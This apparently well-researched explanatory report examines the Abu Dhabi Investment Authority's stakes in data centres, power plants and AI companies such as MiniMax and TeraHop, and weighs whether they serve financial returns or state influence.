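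GLP said in a press release, quoted by its lawyers at Baker McKenzie (2025), that the first payment should help it expand in logistics, digital infrastructure and renewable energy, but it did not say how much would go to each. ADIA handled the deal as a property investment. Mohamed Al Qubaisi, the head of its real estate department, said the deal would increase the fund's exposure to "new economy sectors", according to Caproasia. Reddy's account of the annual review includes a real estate investment, for logistics and digital infrastructure, in the Greater China business of an unnamed partner, probably GLP.

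Revenue at GLP's data centres in China rose 32 per cent in 2025, and the business delivered more than 420 MW of IT capacity during the year, Mingtiandi (2026) reported. Two days before the ADIA deal, GLP announced that another government investor, a state-owned company from Zhejiang province, would put 2.5 billion yuan directly into the China data centre business. ADIA's investment is harder to count as data centre money because it went into the whole group.

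The $600 million in Vantage and the roughly $200 million in the US are the only sums ADIA is known to have put into data centres alone. Together they are about 0.07 per cent of the $1.1 trillion that Global SWF estimates ADIA manages. The true share is higher, because ADIA also owns part of Landmark and GLP and almost certainly holds shares in listed data centre companies through its index investments.

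ADIA does not appear to have announced another data centre purchase in 2026. Some purchases may still become public, since its annual review for 2025 came out only in September 2026.

### Power plants and a utility

ADIA has also invested in companies that supply electricity. In January 2025 it announced a $500 million investment in Alpha Generation (AlphaGen), which owns more than 11 GW of power plants in six US states, according to Arab News' *Sovereign fund ADIA invests $500m in US power firm AlphaGen* (2025). The private equity firm ArcLight Capital Partners had formed AlphaGen a year earlier to manage its power investments. UAE Preferred's *ADIA Invests $500M in US Power Infrastructure Company AlphaGen* (2025) described ADIA's holding as a minority stake and the plants as mainly gas-fired.

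ADIA paid about $45 per kilowatt of AlphaGen's capacity, a small fraction of the roughly $1,330 per kilowatt that Talen agreed to pay for ECP's existing gas plants. ADIA must therefore have bought only part of AlphaGen, though its share of the equity could be sizeable if the company has a lot of debt.

In its 2024 review, ADIA linked the purchase to US electricity consumption, which it expected to grow 3 per cent a year until 2030 because of AI data centres, electric vehicles and the electrification of industry. AlphaGen's plants already existed, unlike ADQ's planned captive power plants, so the purchase itself added no generating capacity. If data centres push up electricity prices, AlphaGen should earn more from the same plants, and other consumers would pay part of the increase.

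DigitalBridge agreed in May 2026 to buy ArcLight, according to 凤凰网's summary. If the sale goes through, SoftBank, which owns DigitalBridge, will own the managers that invested alongside ADIA in Vantage, Landmark and AlphaGen.

In 2025 ADIA agreed to invest in a US utility company and a gas-fired power asset, again giving rising electricity demand as the reason. Reddy names neither, and the descriptions are too general to identify them. The gas asset is probably not AlphaGen, which ADIA already covered in its review for 2024. A regulated utility would be a different sort of investment from a power plant. Regulators let it earn a return on what it spends on lines and substations, so it would profit from data centres mainly by building the equipment that connects them.

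### What ADIA likes about these assets

ADIA says it looks for infrastructure with "long term, consistent cashflow" in countries with stable laws and regulation. A leased data centre fits that description well because the tenant usually signs a contract for many years and pays for the space and power it has reserved, even if it uses less. ADIA credited "long-term contracted revenues" for the steady results of its infrastructure investments in 2024.

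The case for investing also rests on the idea that customers can't do without data centres. ADIA lists digital infrastructure with transport, utilities and energy. When it invested in Vantage, AlRemeithi said that AI and cloud computing were driving demand for data centres in the region. But unlike a town, which can't switch water companies, a cloud company can move much of its computing to another data centre when its lease ends.

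### Few tenants, scarce power and too many buildings

Data centre landlords often depend on very few customers. One customer leases all of a 16 MW building that Vantage Data Centers runs in Cyberjaya, Malaysia. The largest campuses also have few possible tenants, because only a handful of companies need hundreds of megawatts. ADIA is exposed to many of the same companies through the stock market. According to The National, ADIA warned in its latest annual report that an "unusually narrow group of large companies" had driven share returns, and that markets had become more sensitive to those companies' capital spending. If they cut that spending, ADIA's shareholdings and data centres could lose value at the same time.

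Investors now worry more about access to energy than about technology becoming obsolete, their traditional fear, according to Asthana (2026) in *AI power demand forces investors to rewrite infra risk*. In an October survey from Adipec, an energy industry event in Abu Dhabi, 81 per cent of energy executives thought that forecasts underestimated AI's demand for power, Essaid (2026) reported in *AI power demand underestimated, say 81% of energy executives*. People who sell energy have an interest in expecting high demand, but the International Energy Agency also expects data centres to use a lot of power, about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or an average of around 108 GW.

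Vantage executive Jeff Tench testified at a US Senate hearing on electricity demand in July 2025, and senators later asked him how to stop data centres from shifting costs to other consumers. In his written answers, he committed Vantage to paying its "fair share" for grid infrastructure. If regulators set that share higher, new data centres will cost more.

A power shortage would hurt some of ADIA's stakes and help others. Vantage would be unable to open its planned sites on time, but finished data centres would become harder to replace, and AlphaGen could charge more for its electricity. ADIA's power investments therefore partly hedge against the main danger to its data centres.

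ADIA's power stakes would be little help if the industry built too many data centres, because empty ones use hardly any electricity. The evidence for overbuilding is mixed. Stargate, the data centre project of OpenAI, SoftBank and others, has moved more slowly than its backers hoped and shelved its British plans, according to Baldock. SB Energy, which is building large data centres for OpenAI, slowed its preparations for a share offering, and OpenAI postponed its own, according to 凤凰网. These delays suggest that money is becoming harder to raise, but they don't show that finished buildings lack tenants. GLP's growth and Vantage's full building in Cyberjaya suggest that demand is strong for now.

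Overbuilding would hurt the planned part of Vantage's 1 GW most, since it may not yet have tenants. In the finished American buildings, existing leases would protect the rent until they expired, provided the tenants could still pay. Landmark's ground rent would probably last longer, because the owner of a half-empty data centre must keep paying it to keep the building.

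## ADIA's holdings in AI companies, and what its stakes are for

ADIA's best-documented investment in a developer of AI models is the $65 million it put into Shanghai-based MiniMax when that company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. ADIA has also invested in TeraHop, which makes optical parts for data centres, and SK Specialty, a South Korean maker of gases for chip production. Abu Dhabi's much larger stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI belong mainly to MGX. ADIA probably has far more money in AI through ordinary shares in big American technology companies than through any AI deal it has announced.

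### MiniMax

Yan Junjie, a former executive of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, founded MiniMax in early 2022. Its models generate text, audio, images, video and music. In the first nine months of 2025, the company had revenue of $53 million and lost about $186 million, even after accounting adjustments. It planned to spend most of the money from the share sale on research over five years.

ADIA was a cornerstone investor, meaning it agreed before the offering to invest a fixed amount in return for guaranteed shares. Its $65 million was the largest investment by any of the 14 cornerstone investors, and more than twice what the Chinese technology group Alibaba put in. The guarantee was valuable because other institutions asked for more than 70 times the shares available to them, according to PE Insights' *GIC and Baillie Gifford back MiniMax in $619m Hong Kong AI IPO*.

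ADIA should have received roughly 3.07 million shares for the $65 million it invested in MiniMax's IPO. MiniMax sold the shares at HK$165, the top of the price range, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*, and the prospectus it filed with the Hong Kong exchange lists 3,065,040 shares for ADIA at that price. Some press reports, such as MEXC's *Adia backs IPO of Chinese AI startup MiniMax* (2025), a news item reposted by a crypto exchange, put the number at 3.35 million. That figure is correct only at HK$151 a share, the bottom of the range reported in The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax's IPO* (2026).

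MiniMax's shares closed their first day of trading at HK$345, according to MEXC's *Adia-backed 'AI Tiger' MiniMax doubles share price on IPO debut* (2026). ADIA's holding was then worth about $136 million, more than double what it had paid, but almost all of that gain has since been lost.

| Date | Share price | Value of 3,065,040 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offering, January 2026 | HK$165 | $65 million |
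| First day's close, 9 January | HK$345 | $136 million |
| Close, 3 December | About HK$133 | $52 million |
| Close, 4 December | About HK$155 | $61 million |
| Midday, 7 December | HK$175 | $69 million |

The last price comes from 伊万's *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (2026). The two earlier prices follow from the percentage gains in 第一财经's *MINIMAX-W股价一度涨超18%* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%，MiniMax涨超17%* (2026). MiniMax had just released a new model, M4, and its share price rose so fast that ADIA went from a paper loss to a small paper gain in two trading days.

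ADIA may already have sold its MiniMax shares. Cornerstone investors promised to keep their shares for six months from the listing, so ADIA has been free to sell since about 9 July 2026. It would not have had to report a sale, because Hong Kong requires shareholders to report only holdings of at least 5 per cent, and ADIA's was never near that. Even if ADIA sold its original shares, it could own others through index funds, because MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December.

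ADIA's stake in MiniMax began at just under 1 per cent. In July MiniMax issued 35.6 million new shares and HK$6.5 billion of bonds convertible into shares, according to its *COMPLETION OF PLACING OF 35,600,000 NEW CLASS A SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE* (2026). Public Technologies (2026) put the total afterwards at about 349 million shares, so ADIA's original holding fell to 0.88 per cent.

ADIA's 0.88 per cent of the shares gives it about 0.3 per cent of the votes, because the founders' shares carry ten votes each on most matters and ADIA's carry one. Yan alone had about 72 per cent of the votes at the listing. The cornerstone investors received no board seats and no special rights apart from the guaranteed shares.

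### TeraHop and SK Specialty

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Copper wires lose too much signal at high speeds over longer distances, so data centres use optical fibre. A transceiver at each end of the fibre turns electrical signals into light and back. If the transceivers are too slow, expensive chips sit idle until data arrives.

TeraHop belongs to Zhongji Innolight, a leading Chinese supplier of these transceivers. In April 2026 ADIA (2026) announced that a wholly owned subsidiary had invested in TeraHop's latest funding round, which was to pay for more factories and research. ADIA did not disclose the sum or the size of the stake. Hamad Shahwan Aldhaheri, who heads ADIA's private equity department, expected TeraHop to become more important in the data centre supply chain and to bring "attractive risk-adjusted returns".

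SK Specialty has a less direct connection to AI. One of its main products is nitrogen trifluoride, a gas chipmakers use to clean the sealed chambers where they deposit thin layers of material on silicon wafers. Without cleaning, residue on the chamber walls would spoil later wafers. AI increases demand for such gases because it needs more processors and memory chips, but making display panels and the chips in phones and cars requires them too. Reddy lists the company among ADIA's industrial investments for 2025, alongside Alvest, which makes airport ground equipment, but doesn't say how much ADIA invested.

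Suppliers can do well whichever AI developer wins, since rival laboratories need the same optical links and chips, but they are still vulnerable to a general fall in data centre spending. Their shares also do not always rise with those of the developers. On 4 December, MiniMax gained more than 17 per cent while Zhongji Innolight's Hong Kong shares fell more than 8 per cent.

### The stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

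"Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund" can mean any of several investors. ADIA is the best known abroad, so people can easily mistake MGX's stakes in AI companies for ADIA's. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) described MGX's strategy as investing in rival developers and in the data centres that supply their computing power.

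Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which left MGX with a paper gain of about $20 billion, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). The gain is around 300 times the amount ADIA invested in MiniMax. Rahman (2026), in *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions through blockbuster*, named the Emirati property company Damac, which is not a state fund, among Anthropic's early investors.

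There is no public sign that ADIA bought shares in any of the three developers directly. It could easily own some indirectly. Outside managers run 37 per cent of its portfolio, and a private equity or venture fund in which ADIA is one of many investors might hold shares in any of the three. In that case the fund's manager would have chosen the company, and ADIA would normally have no vote in it.

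Since Anthropic's listing, ADIA can also acquire a stake in the company through the part of its portfolio that tracks market indexes, without anyone at ADIA deciding to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, roughly 0.1 per cent of the value of developed countries' stock markets. If an index gave the company that weight and ADIA had $200 billion tracking the index, ADIA would own about $200 million of Anthropic shares, three times its investment in MiniMax.

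By the same arithmetic, ADIA's holdings in companies that have been in the indexes for years should be much larger. ADIA keeps 32 to 42 per cent of its portfolio in developed-market shares, or $350 billion to $460 billion on Global SWF's estimate of its assets. In its 2024 review, ADIA noted that the ten largest companies made up almost 40 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. If ADIA had $200 billion in US shares, in the same proportions as the index, nearly $80 billion would be in ten companies, most of them technology firms that build AI, sell chips for it or rent out computing power. The real figure could be well above or below this, since ADIA also picks shares actively, but even a thousandth of that estimate would be more than its stake in MiniMax.

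### Sheikh Hamed's view of AI

In his letter for ADIA's 2024 review, managing director Sheikh Hamed said he expected AI to "transform society" and open up new ways of working. But he also wrote that hopes of an AI revolution had "largely overshadowed valuation concerns", and that the dominance of a few US companies made it hard for investors to diversify.

A year later he put more weight on industries that use AI or supply it. He wrote in the 2025 review that the benefits of new technology had historically stayed within the technology sector but were "now spilling over into the broader industrial landscape". The National reported that he expected more opportunities in traditional industries as they used the new tools to become more productive. He also warned that rapid adoption could disrupt businesses, and thought that success would depend more on staying diversified than on predicting outcomes.

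AI could be raising profits outside the technology industry through productivity and through spending. If a packaging company makes more with the same staff because of AI, its profits should last even if technology companies stop building data centres. Companies that supply data centres with power equipment, cooling and construction earn more while the building boom lasts. ADIA's review gives new data centres, power lines and chip factories as examples of the wider opportunity, and most of these depend on the budgets of the same few technology companies. An investor who moved from technology shares into turbine makers would own a greater variety of businesses but still carry most of the risk.

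ADIA also uses AI itself. Sheikh Hamed described quantitative models as a core part of how it manages money, leaving staff free to concentrate on decisions where human experience adds the most. The National (2026) reported in May that ADIA's board had discussed improving the fund's AI capability. ADIA's own use of AI has little to do with buying AI companies, though its public statements often mention the two together.

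### How much money goes into AI

ADIA publishes allocation ranges by asset class but does not publish an allocation to AI. In 2025 it raised the range for private equity from 12–17 per cent of the portfolio to 15–20 per cent, which Global SWF estimates equals $165 billion to $220 billion. It also raised the range for financial alternatives, which include hedge funds, from 5–10 per cent to 7–12 per cent, and lowered the range for property from 5–10 per cent to 2–7 per cent. ADIA said the property range fell because other assets had grown while the amount in property had held steady.

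The private equity department made the TeraHop investment, so a higher range gives it more room for similar deals, though the department does not have to make them. The department's other deals in 2025 included a healthcare company, a French diagnostics group, campsites and a larger stake in the ice cream maker Froneri.

One unattributed count of AI spending in 2025 gives $4.9 billion for Mubadala, $1.2 billion for ADIA and $1 billion for ADQ. The count has no list of deals, so it is only a rough guide. ADIA's investments in Vantage and in operating American data centres come to a little over $800 million, and adding the first payment to GLP would bring the total to more than $1.3 billion. The $1.2 billion figure is therefore believable if the count includes data centres and leaves out shares held through indexes. ADIA's investment in MiniMax came too late to be counted. It is unclear whether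 Mubadala's total includes its investments through MGX.

| Fund | AI spending in 2025, by this count | Share of the fund's assets |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | $4.9 billion | 1.3 per cent |
| ADIA | $1.2 billion | 0.1 per cent |
| ADQ | $1 billion | 0.4 per cent |

Relative to its size, Mubadala spent about twelve times as much as ADIA. The gap would still be wide even if the count had a large error.

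### Returns or influence?

The simplest explanation for ADIA's AI investments is that it wants to make money and AI is a large part of the world economy. A fund with $1.1 trillion has to own some of almost everything, and avoiding AI would be a big bet against it. ADIA bought MiniMax shares on the same terms as the other cornerstone investors. According to PE Insights, Singapore's GIC, Norway's Norges Bank and the British asset manager Schroders also bought shares in the offering. Abu Dhabi controls none of them, so ADIA's purchase is poor evidence of a political motive.

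The case for a state strategy starts with the government's goal of making Abu Dhabi a leading centre for AI, which requires foreign chips, models and expertise. Together, Abu Dhabi's investors now own parts of nearly the whole supply chain, from gases and optical links to power plants, data centres and AI developers. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser, chairs ADIA, MGX and the AI company G42, and a council he leads reviews the results of the main state funds. Even without board seats, a government that finances much of an industry gets meetings with its leaders, early knowledge of their plans and some goodwill when it asks for something.

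Sheikh Tahnoon's comments are consistent with both explanations. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, he said that ADIA's work strengthens the UAE's ability to develop "with confidence and stability", and that AI was opening a new chapter for investors. A fund can strengthen that ability just by earning good returns.

ADIA's policy of not seeking control counts against the influence theory, and the terms of the MiniMax deal show that the policy holds in practice. With 0.3 per cent of the votes and no director, ADIA can't make MiniMax open an office in Abu Dhabi, let alone share its models. ADIA may have gained some access to Yan as the largest cornerstone investor. But $65 million is a modest sum for a company that went on to raise many times as much, and once the shares were trading, ADIA had little left to offer or withhold. Its stakes in data centres are larger and might come with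 more rights, though data centre landlords don't control the AI that runs in their buildings.

ADIA does not, as a rule, invest in the UAE, so it can't easily use its money to build a local AI industry. Mubadala can do so more easily. Nearly a quarter of its investments are in the UAE, and technology is the largest area of its new spending, according to Khaleej Times' *Mubadala assets hit $385b as UAE sovereign funds boost global clout*.

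ADIA's buying in both China and the US is harder to interpret, because a diversified investor would do this, but so might a small state that wants good relations with both powers. The UAE depends on American permission to import the most advanced AI chips, and G42 gave up its Chinese investments in early 2024 under pressure from Washington. ADIA, by contrast, took on more managers for Chinese shares in 2025 and became an anchor investor in a China-focused portfolio run by the private equity firm CDH. In 2026 it added MiniMax and TeraHop. These purchases would be strange if ADIA were part of the same AI strategy as G42, because they risk annoying the government whose chips the strategy needs. Abu Dhabi might be keeping its Chinese ties in the fund that worries Washington least, but stakes this small would do little to maintain them.

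The best evidence for the theory that ADIA's stakes are for influence is that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs several organizations, including ADIA and MGX. This makes it possible for him to coordinate their investments, and ADIA's rules can't exclude that possibility. But he has less need to do so because MGX already holds stakes in the leading American developers. He would gain little by using ADIA for the same purpose, and could damage its reputation as a passive investor, which is valuable in the US.

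That reputation matters because of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. It can review purchases that give a foreign investor control. It can also review some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, if the investor gets a board seat, non-public technical information or a part in important decisions. It usually can't review a small shareholding with none of these rights. ADIA has about half of its portfolio in North America, so it has a strong commercial reason to stay passive there, whatever the government in Abu Dhabi might want.

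The Chinese holdings could still cause ADIA trouble in the US. In his investment policy of February 2025, President Trump welcomed passive foreign stakes and promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries, on condition that they avoid partnering with US adversaries, including China. Owning less than 1 per cent of MiniMax is hard to describe as a partnership, but helping to pay for TeraHop's factories is closer to one, especially if American data centres come to rely on its parts. CFIUS reviews are confidential, and no US objection to either investment is publicly known.
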